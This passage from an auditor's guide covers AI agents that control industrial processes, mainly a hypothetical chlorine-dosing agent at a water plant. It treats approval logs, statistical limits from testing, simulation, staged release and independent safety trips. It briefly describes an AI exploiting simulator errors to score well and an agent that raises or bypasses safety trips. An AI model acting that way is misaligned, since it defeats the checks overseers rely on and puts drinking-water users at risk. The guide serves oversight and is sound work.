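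Delay can also cause harm. If nobody answers a request to raise the dose during a storm, the water stays underdosed, so the auditor should check what the system does when a request expires. Because the plant's trip guards only against too much chlorine, it could be reasonable to let the agent raise the dose in larger steps without approval and to require approval for large cuts. This would add some unnecessary chlorine, but operators could focus on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

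### What the plant should be able to produce

A complete approval log shows that the safeguard is in use. Showing that it works takes several kinds of evidence, because each kind either has a possible innocent explanation or misses some problems.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Answers within two or three seconds, too fast to read the inputs | A long delay may mean that the operator was busy elsewhere |
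| Refusals and their reasons | Whether operators cite readings, and whether laboratory results support them | A low number fits both good and careless approval |
| Workload: alarms, other tasks and hours on shift at each request | Requests that arrived when nobody could have judged them | A yearly average hides the storms |
| Seeded-error results, by operator and type of error | How often operators refuse bad recommendations | Operators may expect the test, or the errors may be too easy |
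| Drills in manual operation | How long chlorine stays outside its target, compared with before the agent | A planned drill on a calm day is easier than a real takeover |

Researchers, including Abbas and colleagues, also measure workload with eye trackers and smartwatches. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined how well data on operators' behaviour predict correct responses to alarms. Most plants can start with the alarm log they already have. If 40 alarms arrived in the minute before an approval, that alone is reason to doubt that anyone considered the dose.

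## How much testing shows about behaviour in operation

Operators approve only about six of the dosing agent's 288 daily decisions. For the other 282 or so, the invented plant relies on tests done before the agent started and on how well it has dosed since. An auditor can use both as evidence, but neither reveals rare mistakes well.

### Sixty decisions out of 105,120

Auditors sample because checking everything would take too long. Sampling suits a procedure that people repeat often and in the same way. When the plant's operators made 4,380 dose changes a year, the auditor could check 40 of them against the licence register in an afternoon. An operator who ignored the procedure would probably have ignored it on ordinary days too. Fixed logic needs even fewer checks, because it applies the same rule every time.

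The agent's model is about as consistent as fixed logic, so once it has dosed correctly on one dry night, another 59 similar nights add little evidence. But it also responds to changing conditions, as an operator does, and may make mistakes only in rare conditions.

Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the year's 105,120 decisions at random, compares each with the dose that laboratory samples called for, and finds none wrong. The calculation used for the planted errors gives an upper limit for the share of wrong decisions:

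1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that at most 4.9 per cent of the decisions, or about 5,100 a year, were wrong. To rule out ten wrong doses with the same confidence, the auditor would have to check about 27,000 decisions. Judging whether a dose was right requires a measurement of the water at the time, and no laboratory takes 27,000 samples a year for one pump.

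The calculation assumes random, independent draws. A random draw from the whole year meets this assumption even if the errors come in clusters, but the auditor can only use decisions made close to a laboratory sample, and those are not random if the laboratory samples on weekday mornings. Suppose the auditor instead takes an hour of decisions, twelve in a row, from each of five days. The twelve will nearly all be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with a rough correction:

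effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of decisions, *m* is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With *n* = 60, *m* = 12 and ρ = 0.9, the 60 decisions are equivalent to 5.5 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9 to about 42 per cent.

Even a properly random sample will probably miss errors that cluster in a rare plant state. If the plant has five six-hour storms a year and the agent underdoses through all of them, it makes 360 wrong decisions, or 0.34 per cent of the total. A sample of 60 decisions would have about an 81 per cent chance of missing all of them. The limit of 4.9 per cent would still be correct, but people would have received underdosed water during all five storms. In a year without storms, no sample could find the fault, and the result would be a poor guide to the following year.

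The auditor could sample only the storms, but five storms would be closer to five tests than to 360, because decisions within one storm tend to go right or wrong together. If the agent handled all five correctly, it could still fail in up to 45 per cent of storms. Getting that limit below 10 per cent would take 29 storms without a failure, or almost six years, and the supplier would probably replace the model before then.

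### What failure-free running time shows

Companies that run AI on real plants usually report how long it ran, not how many decisions somebody checked. Running time supports a similar calculation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short intervals, each with a chance λ*t*/*n* of containing a failure. The chance of no failure in the whole period is

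(1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as *n* grows

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *t* ≈ 3 / *t*

A year without a failure rules out only failure rates above about three a year. Ruling out a rate above one failure in ten years takes 30 years without a failure, so nobody can show by observation alone that an agent is as reliable as engineers require protective systems to be. Running the agent at ten plants would shorten this to three years, but only if all ten used the same version under similar conditions.

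The result also depends on what counts as a failure. One failure in the period raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a company that classes that failure as "operator assistance" improves its result by about a third.

### The 35-day run at a Japanese chemical plant

The best-known example is a field test by the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR. According to Yokogawa (2022), an AI system controlled a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had set this column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not cope with sudden weather changes while also making the most of waste heat. The AI set the valves directly, so it had more direct control than the dosing agent, whose setpoints pass through a conventional controller.

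Thirty-five days without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 31 a year, or one every twelve days. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. Nobody involved is likely to have expected the column to fail that often, since the engineers also had simulator results, checks against past data and their own knowledge of the process. But evidence for a much lower rate has to come from those other sources, because 35 days is too short a run to provide it.

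The companies also don't say exactly what would have counted as a failure. They report that the products met their standards and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, quotes plant staff who recall that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators may just have been nervous, but an auditor would want a record of each call, with the state of the column at the time and what the operator did next.

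After a maintenance shutdown, the companies resumed the test and ran it for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that no problems were observed, that the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted it. Close to a year of running lowers the upper limit to about three failures a year. The change of seasons may be more valuable than the extra days, because the first test took place entirely in winter and the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the year.

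Yokogawa's two later accounts seem to conflict about which model ran. The 2023 release says the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, while the other account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. They could be describing different shutdowns. If the model changed, the 35 days are evidence about a version the plant no longer uses. Leaving them out would hardly change the limit here, because they are a small part of the total, but at a plant that updates its model every month, no version could build up more than a month of failure-free time.

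Members of the plant's production team, who have worked with the model daily, told Yokogawa that its reliability was "100%" and that they could stop it and return to the ordinary control system if it went wrong. Their confidence is some evidence of reliability, but an agent that fails once every two years on average would also have a failure-free year about 61 per cent of the time.

### Google's data centres, 2018

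An earlier system, which controlled cooling in Google's data centres, made decisions at the same pace as the dosing agent. Google and its AI company DeepMind built the first version in 2016 to recommend how to run the cooling, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Managers decided whether to follow the advice. In August 2018 Google announced that it had handed control to the algorithm at several sites, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

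Heat Pumping Technologies' *Google puts cooling under AI control* (2018) explains that every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict the effects of possible adjustments. The system ran in the cloud, and the data centre's operators supervised it. The local control system verified actions before carrying them out, one of eight safety mechanisms mentioned in Packt Hub's *Google gives artificial intelligence full control over cooling its data centers*.

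The advisory version saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy and the autonomous version around 30 per cent on average. The two figures may cover different sites and starting points, so the gap doesn't show that autonomy made the system worse. Neither figure is much use for estimating how often the system made a harmful choice, because a system could average 30 per cent savings over a year and still have operated dangerously for an afternoon. The figures are also from the year of the launch, so an auditor should treat them as a record of past performance.

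### More recent deployments

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were controlling a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a solvent called an amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. In initial results, it used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement doesn't state the number of failures or hours of operation, so outsiders can't calculate a limit like the one for the JSR column.

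Yokogawa claims that its AI agents can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* repeats the claim without the qualification, and adds that the agents are robust enough for critical energy applications. An auditor should ask which unfamiliar situations the engineers tried and what the agents did in them.

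At a Japanese cement plant, a system by the automation company ABB combines model predictive control with AI. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports that it ran automatically more than 90 per cent of the time in the initial phase and cut manual interventions by about 80 per cent. An auditor should ask what happened during the rest of the time. If operators take over whenever conditions become difficult, the record of automatic operation covers only the easy hours and makes the system look better than it is. CemNet says the system kept effective control even in abnormal conditions, which suggests that the record included some difficult hours, but only a log of when and why operators took over could confirm this.

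More plants may soon have to make these judgements. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the company is making AI functions standard in its main control system, with sales starting on 19 November 2026. A small plant that gets AI with its next upgrade may have only the vendor's test results from somebody else's process.

### Simulation

CISA tells operators to test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems, and only then in production. Tests in the first stage can be repeated quickly because they use rough simulations, in which software calculates how the plant would respond to each action.

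The great advantage of simulation is that engineers can test the dosing agent in a storm at any time. If the agent handles 3,000 different simulated storms without a failure, its failure rate in such storms is probably below 0.1 per cent. The real plant would take 600 years to go through that many storms. Engineers can also combine events that rarely coincide, such as a storm, a faulty sensor and the planning agent's highest flow.

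These results depend on the simulator modelling storms correctly. If engineers built it from the same two dry years of data as the agent's model, the simulated rain might use up too little chlorine, and the agent would pass 3,000 tests with the same fault it has in operation. Krans and Idzikowski expect companies to test agents on digital twins (detailed simulations of a particular plant) before giving them more autonomy. But they warn that mathematical models that work in the normal range can fail at physical extremes, a warning that applies to the simulator as much as to the agent.

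To validate a simulator, engineers set aside the plant data from one period while building it, then check whether the simulator predicts what happened then. That period has to include the conditions that matter, because close agreement over three dry months is good evidence only about dry weather.

Yokogawa's system learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and receives a score for how well each one worked. An agent trained this way can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and it will score well for doing so when tested in the same simulator. To address this problem, Yokogawa and JSR sensibly built the simulator from the plant's design information, then checked the trained model against past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems.

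Agents built on language models need many more runs, because their answers to the same case can vary. If the planning agent chooses a dangerous schedule in 2 per cent of runs, a single run will look fine 98 per cent of the time. Engineers would need 149 clean runs of that case to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. A supplier who reports that its agent passed 200 scenarios should also report how many times it ran each one.

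### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller, and perhaps the real gateway, to a simulated process. The simulator sends the controller signals like those from the plant and receives the commands that would otherwise go to the pump.

This catches faults in the connection between the systems. The controller might be configured for doses in tenths of a milligram and read 1.8 as 0.18, or the agent's commands might arrive late when the network is busy. Engineers can also disconnect equipment during a test. At the invented plant, they could disconnect the turbidity meter for 40 minutes during a simulated storm and check whether the agent keeps using the old reading, as it did before Keller approved the 1.80 mg/L dose.

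The real equipment also slows testing because it normally runs in real time. Twenty-nine simulated six-hour storms would take just over a week, while software alone could run them much faster. CISA notes that virtualised controllers can speed up testing where the physical effects don't need modelling. The water is still simulated, so a hardware test can't show that the simulator's chemistry is right.

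### Running beside the operator

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live readings and calculates doses while an operator still sets the real ones. The readings now include real weather and sensor faults. Yokogawa and JSR similarly checked the AI against real-time data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Operators then entered its valve settings by hand before the AI took direct control.

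The agent isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from the operator. Suppose the operator sets a chlorine dose of 1.80 mg/L and 0.80 remains after the contact tank, so the water has used up 1.00. The agent would have set 1.50, leaving 0.50. With 60 minutes of contact time, the product of concentration and time would have been 30, double the required 15. Both doses were safe and the agent's used less chlorine, but an auditor who counted disagreements as errors would have marked the better dose as a mistake.

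A serious limitation of shadow mode is that the agent's doses don't affect the readings it receives, which result from the operator's doses. In operation, the water spends an hour in the contact tank, so the agent makes twelve decisions before it sees the effect of the first. A badly tuned agent might keep raising the dose during that hour, then overreact to the high reading and cut the dose too far. In shadow mode the operator keeps the chlorine steady, so these swings never develop.

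### Staged release

The plant can learn how the agent handles the effects of its own actions only by letting it act, and a staged release limits the harm during that time. At Fadhili, Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, extending them from one section to the next until they controlled the core of the process. The invented plant might start by requiring approval for every dose, then let the agent act alone during the day within limits of 1.4 to 1.8 mg/L, and later widen those limits.

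Success in one stage is only partial evidence for the next. If an agent is prevented from dosing below 1.4 mg/L, testing won't reveal that it would have chosen 1.0 at the wrong moment, unless the plant also logs the doses it selected before the limit was applied. Operators probably also watch more closely during a trial, as the phone calls at the JSR plant suggest.

Plants should preferably end a stage once the agent has been through a written list of conditions, such as three storms, a filter cleaning and a lost sensor connection. They are tempted to use a fixed date instead, but thirty days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 36 a year, and if the weather was calm, they provide no evidence about storms. Waiting for every condition on the list could keep an agent in approval mode for a year, which the managers who bought it won't like. They could shorten the wait by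 letting the agent act alone in dry weather and returning it to approval mode when turbidity rises.

### Comparing the agent with the operators

Operators make mistakes too, so a fair test compares the agent's results with theirs. Counting wrong decisions is misleading because it makes the agent look far worse just for making decisions more often. Suppose operators set ten wrong doses out of 4,380 in their last year by hand, and the agent sets 240 wrong ones out of 105,120 in its first. Each operator's dose stayed in force for two hours and each of the agent's for five minutes, so the water had the wrong dose for 20 hours in both years.

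Those 20 hours could still differ in how dangerous they were. Ten two-hour errors are different from one error by the agent that lasted a whole storm, so the auditor should also look at the longest continuous error and at how far the dose was off. The comparison also has to cover similar weather. If the operators' year had five storms and the agent's had two, the auditor should compare how each performed during storms, even though two storms are too few to support much of a conclusion.

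### The test evidence an auditor should ask for

The most useful document is a table of test coverage by plant state. The invented plant's might look like this after a year.

| Plant state | Live decisions | Separate live episodes | Simulated runs | Failures found | Simulator checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 100,632 | Not counted | 500 | None | Three months of withheld data |
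| Heavy rain | 360 | 5 storms | 3,000 | 12 in simulation, all in earlier versions | One storm |
| Algal bloom | 4,032 | 1 bloom | 400 | 2 in simulation, both in earlier versions | Nothing |
| Lost sensor connection | 96 | 8 outages | 200 | 1 in a hardware test | Past outages |
| River water instead of reservoir water | 0 | None | 300 | None | Nothing |

The column of live decisions is the easiest to misread, because a large count can come from a single event. All 4,032 decisions during the algal bloom come from one bloom. The perfect score in the river-water row means very little, because nobody has checked the simulator against river water.

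Failures in the table are a good sign, provided that engineers fixed them and retested the agent on new cases. If they reused the same cases, the retest may show only that they adjusted the model until it passed those. If a supplier reports no failures, the tests may have been too easy, or the supplier may be reporting only the version that passed. A version that fails in 5 per cent of storms has about a 36 per cent chance of passing a test of 20 storms. If the supplier tries five equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 89 per cent. The auditor should ask for the results of every version tested, including the abandoned ones.

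The auditor can then compare the table with the delegation register, which lists the plant states in which the agent may act alone. This evidence supports listing ordinary weather. Heavy rain is arguable, because the agent handled five storms well but engineers have checked the simulator against only one storm. River water should not be listed. If it is, the auditor should ask the director who signed the entry what evidence supported it.

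## Whether independent safety systems make up for a wrong decision

No table of tests can include every mistake the dosing agent might make. Engineers who design protective equipment could reply that the table doesn't need to, because a separate system stops the process whatever the agent does. At the invented plant, a trip stops the dosing pump when the chlorine reading is too high, whether an operator, the agent or an intruder set the dose.

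Koelemij (2026) argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that designing for process safety means assuming any operator, controller or sensor can eventually be wrong, and working out how to keep the process safe when that happens. Koelemij would let AI optimise a process but keep the protective functions deterministic, independently validated and outside the AI's authority. This is one consultant's opinion, but it follows a long-standing principle of process safety.

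The reply is strong because the trip works even if nobody understands the model. But it assumes that the agent triggers the trip about as rarely as the operators did, that no single fault can make both the agent and the trip respond wrongly, and that the trip can detect the harm.

### How the standards rate a trip

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes IEC 61508 as a basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry. IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries and, according to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), covers the specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance of safety instrumented systems. Each job such a system does, such as stopping the pump when chlorine is high, is a safety instrumented function.

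Engineers begin with a hazard study, in which they list what could go wrong and decide how rarely it may happen. They then work out how reliable each function must be and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 61511 has two scales for this, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set side by side:

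| Level | Chance of failing on each demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. A trip that fails exactly once in 100 demands is at the most reliable end of the SIL 1 range.

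In a functional safety assessment, at least one senior assessor must come from outside the design team. The assessors read the hazard study, the written requirements for each function and the failure data used in the calculations. They also assess the equipment throughout its life. The guidance to the 2003 edition, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2003), has chapters on factory tests, installation, validation, proof testing and modification. In a proof test, technicians trigger the function to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency.

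Assessors examine the trip more rigorously than most safeguards, but they rate it against the number of demands in the hazard study, which is how often the trip is expected to be needed. If the study dates from when operators set the dose, the assessors could find the trip in perfect order while relying on a number that no longer applies.

### The calculation for the dosing agent

In a layer-of-protection analysis, engineers multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each protection fails. With the trip as the only protection,

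hazards a year = demands a year × chance that the trip fails

Suppose the invented plant's trip acts when residual chlorine in the water reaches 2.0 mg/L, the plant's own limit. With operators making the decisions, the hazard study's estimate was 0.1 demands on the trip a year, or one every ten years. The trip fails once in 100 demands, so water above the limit should get past it 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

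The agent is slow to lower the dose after storms. It keeps the dose at 2.8 mg/L when the water uses up only 0.7, which leaves 2.1. If demands on the trip rise to two a year, the hazard occurs 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. That is twenty times the planned rate, although the trip is unchanged and would still pass its proof test.

Simple multiplication overstates the hazard when demands are frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the example of a trip that fails once in 25 years, has a proof test every year and faces 100 demands a year. Multiplying gives two hazards a year, which is impossible, because the hazard can't occur more often than the trip fails. For a trip with a single set of equipment, King instead uses

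hazards a year = λ(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

Here λ is the number of dangerous failures of the trip per year, *D* is the number of demands per year, and *T* is the number of years between proof tests. If the invented plant tests its trip every year, a hidden fault lasts half a year on average, so λ is 0.02 to give the failure chance of 0.01 (0.02 × 0.5). With two demands a year, the hazard occurs about 0.013 times a year, which is 13 times the planned rate instead of 20. The hazard rate can't exceed 0.02 a year, however many demands the agent causes.

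The trip also causes a problem when it works, because it stops the dosing and water flows into the contact tank without chlorine until somebody restarts the pump. This would have happened about once in ten years under the operators, and now it happens twice a year.

An agent could also make the plant safer. If it kept the chlorine steady enough that demands on the trip fell to 0.02 a year, the same trip would reduce the hazard rate to 0.0002 a year.

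### More than one demand a year

IEC 61511 puts a function in low-demand mode if it faces no more than one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. Intertek (2026) compares low-demand mode to a home smoke alarm, which checks for smoke all the time but isn't expected to respond to it more than once a year. A function that keeps the process safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode.

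The distinction matters because frequent demands are likely to expose a hidden fault before the next proof test does. How often the trip breaks then matters more than the share of demands it misses, so the table has a second scale. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 permits either scale in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on how to choose.

The choice changes the SIL required at the invented plant. By multiplication, getting back to 0.001 hazards a year with two demands a year means the trip can fail on at most 0.0005 of those demands, which is SIL 3. On the hourly scale, 0.001 hazards a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 2. The existing trip is only SIL 1 on either scale.

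The plant would need duplicate equipment whichever scale it used, because IEC 61511 requires all SIL 3 functions, and SIL 2 functions in high-demand mode, to keep working despite one hardware fault. The requirement doesn't apply to SIL 2 functions in low-demand mode. More frequent proof tests could also reduce the calculated hazard, but by King's formula the plant would have to test the trip about every 19 days. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that frequent tests wear out the equipment, and suggest giving some credit for times when the trip worked in a real demand.

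A safety function can be in high-demand mode without the plant's engineers realising it. King describes an oil and gas project whose engineers expected a pressure trip to face few demands, until the operations staff estimated about 22 a year. Only eight of the 273 functions in the data King gathered from specialists were in high-demand mode. Engineers apparently design most trips for rare demands, so an agent that upsets the process more often than operators did could push some of them into high-demand mode, which their designers hadn't planned for.

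### A demand rate that nobody has measured

Hazard studies commonly assume that an ordinary control loop fails dangerously about once in ten years. Engineers have decades of experience with such loops, but none with a newly trained dosing model. By the formula for failure-free running, the plant would have to run for thirty years without a demand on the safety system to rule out a rate above one demand every ten years.

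An increase in the demand rate shows up much sooner. If the true rate were still 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the agent's first year would be only about 0.5 per cent. Two trips in that year would be strong evidence against the hazard study, and the auditor shouldn't accept chance as the explanation.

Engineers could also count how often the remaining chlorine passed 1.7 mg/L in the agent's first year and in the operators' last few years. These near misses are more common than trips, so a difference between the two periods would appear sooner than with trips.

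### One fault that reaches both the agent and the trip

The multiplication is valid only if whatever causes the demand doesn't also disable the trip. A shared chlorine sensor breaks this condition. Suppose the sensor fouls and sticks at 0.3 mg/L about once in 20 years. The agent raises the dose, eventually to 3.0 mg/L, which leaves 2.3 mg/L in the water. The trip should act at 2.0 mg/L, but it also reads 0.3, so it does nothing.

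This fault alone creates a hazard 0.05 times a year, fifty times the planned rate, and the trip's chance of failing no longer affects that figure. A conventional feedback loop would make the same mistake, so the weakness isn't specific to AI. But an operator might have doubted a reading that stayed flat while the dose doubled.

Adding a second sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Both readings will be wrong if the sensors draw water through the same small pipe and it gets blocked, or if a technician calibrates them with the same faulty solution. The trip that stops the pump can have a similar weakness. If it sends its stop command through the controller that receives the agent's setpoints, the pump keeps running when that controller freezes. A trip with its own relay to cut the pump's power avoids that fault.

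### An agent that can reach the trip

Koelemij argues that AI should have no permission to alter shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. Otherwise, an agent could raise the trip level from 2.0 to 4.0 mg/L. Bypasses deserve as much attention as changes to trip settings because plants use them routinely. Before cleaning the trip's sensor, for example, a technician switches the trip off so that it doesn't stop the pump.

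Bypassing the trip for 88 hours a year disables it 1 per cent of the time. If demands arrive at random, this roughly doubles its chance of failing, from 0.01 to 0.02. The effect is worse if the bypass coincides with bad weather, when the agent makes more mistakes.

Even without access to the safety trip, an agent can influence when it is bypassed. Suppose the invented plant's planning agent also schedules maintenance, and it puts sensor cleaning, which requires bypassing the trip, on wet days because the plant produces less water then. The trip would be off in the weather when the plant is most likely to need it. An auditor who checked only whether the agent's account could write to the safety system would miss this, so auditors should also compare the bypass log with storm dates.

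To test for direct access, the auditor can use the agent's account to try to change the trip level and set a bypass, with the pump isolated. Both attempts should fail. A bypass that requires a physical key gives better evidence than a software permission, because no one can set it through an account alone.

### Harm that stays inside every limit

The trip can't help at all in the original storm example, because it guards against high chlorine and the agent doses too little.

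The plant could add a trip for low chlorine, but engineers would have to decide what it should do. Stopping the dosing pump would make the underdosing worse. Shutting off the water is safer for a while, but the town would lose water for fighting fires, and low pressure can let contamination into the pipes. Many chemical processes can safely sit idle, but a safe idle state is harder to find for a public water supply.

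A low-chlorine trip would also miss the case in which the dosing and planning agents both go to their limits, which leaves 0.3 mg/L of chlorine in contact with the water for only half the usual 60 minutes. If engineers set the new trip at 0.25 mg/L, which is enough over the full period, it would not activate at 0.3 mg/L. A trip based on chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time would activate, but engineers would know to install one only if somebody had considered this combination during the hazard study.

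Harm that builds up slowly is even harder for a safety system to catch. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products, and US regulators limit their yearly average. An agent that dosed slightly too much chlorine every day could exceed that limit without the chlorine level ever approaching 2.0 mg/L. Koelemij similarly warns of small setpoint changes that are each plausible but together bring the process closer to a hazard. No trip acts on a yearly average, so plants have to rely on laboratory results and trend charts to catch this kind of harm.

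### Simple checks between the agent and the controller

Reducing the number of demands on a safety system can be cheaper than building a better trip. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do for operators' entries. According to Help Net Security, he would also reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range, and require a person to sign off safety-related changes.

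At the hypothetical plant, these checks should run in equipment the agent can't alter, because a software fault can make the agent skip its own envelope check.

If the cap on speed allows steps of 0.1 mg/L every five minutes, the dose can change by 1.2 mg/L in the hour before the effect of the first step appears at the end of the contact tank. A cap of 0.4 mg/L an hour would prevent that, but raising the dose from 1.2 to 2.4 mg/L in a storm would then take three hours. Engineers could set a tighter cap on decreases than on increases, or let an operator override the cap.

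None of these limits would have stopped the agent from holding 2.8 mg/L after a storm, because that dose is within the envelope and doesn't change. The plant needs a fallback for this case, and a conventional feedback controller could take over from the agent and lower the dose when 1.5 mg/L remains in the water. The threshold has to be well below 2.0 because an hour of overdosed water is already in the tank. If the fallback prevented nine of every ten overdoses, demands would fall from 2 to 0.2 a year and the hazard rate to 0.002 a year, which is still twice the planned rate.

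CISA recommends a fallback for every AI-enabled process. It also tells owners to add the AI's failure states to their functional safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The dosing agent can fail in a way that is hard to notice, because if it crashes and stops sending output, the pump's controller holds the last setpoint. Many of the agent's decisions leave the dose unchanged anyway, so a crashed agent can look like one that is working normally.

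The checks are fixed logic, which makes them much easier to test than the model. With the pump isolated, an engineer could run these tests in a day:

| Check | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Value limit | Send 3.0 mg/L, then 3.1 without approval, 18 (a misplaced decimal point) and a blank | The controller accepts the first, and refuses and logs the rest |
| Speed limit | Raise the dose by 0.1 mg/L every five minutes for an hour | The dose stops rising at the hourly cap |
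| Old data | Freeze the turbidity reading for 15 minutes | The conventional controller takes over |
| Silence | Stop the agent's software | The conventional controller takes over after two missed messages |
| Frozen agent | Resend one message with the same serial number | The system treats it as silence |
| Return | Restart the agent | The conventional controller stays in charge until an operator hands back |

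The auditor should also ask when the conventional controller last ran the plant. Staff may not have adjusted it since the agent was installed, and if chlorine levels swing for an hour after it takes over as the fallback, it could itself trigger the trip. Running it for a day each month would reveal such a problem.

These checks don't replace the trip. They usually run in ordinary control equipment, and if the fallback relies on the same chlorine sensor as the agent, a stuck sensor can make both fail. An engineer who counts them as a protection in the hazard study has to show which faults they survive.

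### AI inside the safety system itself

Some hazards, such as a pattern of readings that precedes poor disinfection, might be easier to detect with a learned model than with a fixed trip level. The standards so far give little guidance on how to show that such a model is reliable enough. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the part on software, covers AI mainly in one line of a table, which recommends against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above but does not ban it. That edition predates current machine learning.

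ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, a safety function without AI that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The invented plant's trip is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that an auditor could enforce.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. For class I, engineers can show compliance with existing safety standards. For class II, they can't do so directly, but extra methods can make up the difference. For class III, no satisfactory methods are known. According to the reprinted introduction, compliance is easier to show where a known scientific relationship underlies the model. The introduction also warns that training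 can overemphasise common data and miss extreme but critical conditions, as happened with the dosing agent after two dry years. If a model continues to learn in service, its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested.

The third edition of IEC 61508 should give these classes more weight. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I software, and also to class II software if the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 are met. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* lists the new Part 3 as registered for final approval on 1 June 2026. The wording could still change, and an auditor should check whether Part 3 has since been published.

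TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. Its first part will set requirements for the same three uses, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and the second will give guidance. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II.

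From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation is due to require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". A supplier of a learned trip for a dosing machine might need an outside assessor, whereas providers of infrastructure systems under the AI Act can assess their own systems. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before installation. The rule wouldn't cover the dosing agent as long as it only chooses doses and performs no safety function.

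Even without these legal questions, a trip controlled by a learned model would be hard to justify. Engineers would need 299 successful responses in a row, in conditions that represent real emergencies, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in 100. A relay and a fixed limit of 2.0 mg/L are far easier to test. Given CISA's warning against using AI such as language models for safety decisions, the plant would do better to let a learned model raise an alarm and leave the trip to conventional equipment.

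### The evidence to ask for

The auditor should first compare the demand rate before and after the handover. The trip's log shows when it acted, and the historian shows when the chlorine passed 2.0 mg/L and the trip should have acted. The counts must use the same definition of a demand in both periods, because Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 doesn't formally define one. The earlier rate is also uncertain, because one demand in the operators' last ten years is compatible with any rate up to about 0.47 a year. At that rate, the chance of two demands in a single year would be about 8 per cent, so the auditor should look at the near misses before blaming the agent.

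The auditor should check the hazard study next. The handover to the agent was a change that needed a review, and the plant should have revised the study before the agent first acted alone. The revised study should list the agent, stale readings, a faulty update and the combination with the planning agent as causes of demands on the safety system. It should give the expected demand rate, the reasons for it and the SIL that follows. It should also name the protection that would detect each hazard, though there may be none for underdosing.

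Drawings alone don't prove that the trip is separate from the agent, so the auditor should trace the trip's path from the water to the pump and note every pipe, sensor, power supply, controller and account the two share. Then a technician disconnects the agent's network and sensor, feeds the trip a reading of 2.1 mg/L, and checks that the pump stops. Finally, the auditor adds records of failed writes from the agent's account and of the hours the trip was bypassed.

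If the study is still based on 0.1 demands a year but the log records two, the auditor has a finding even if the trip worked both times.
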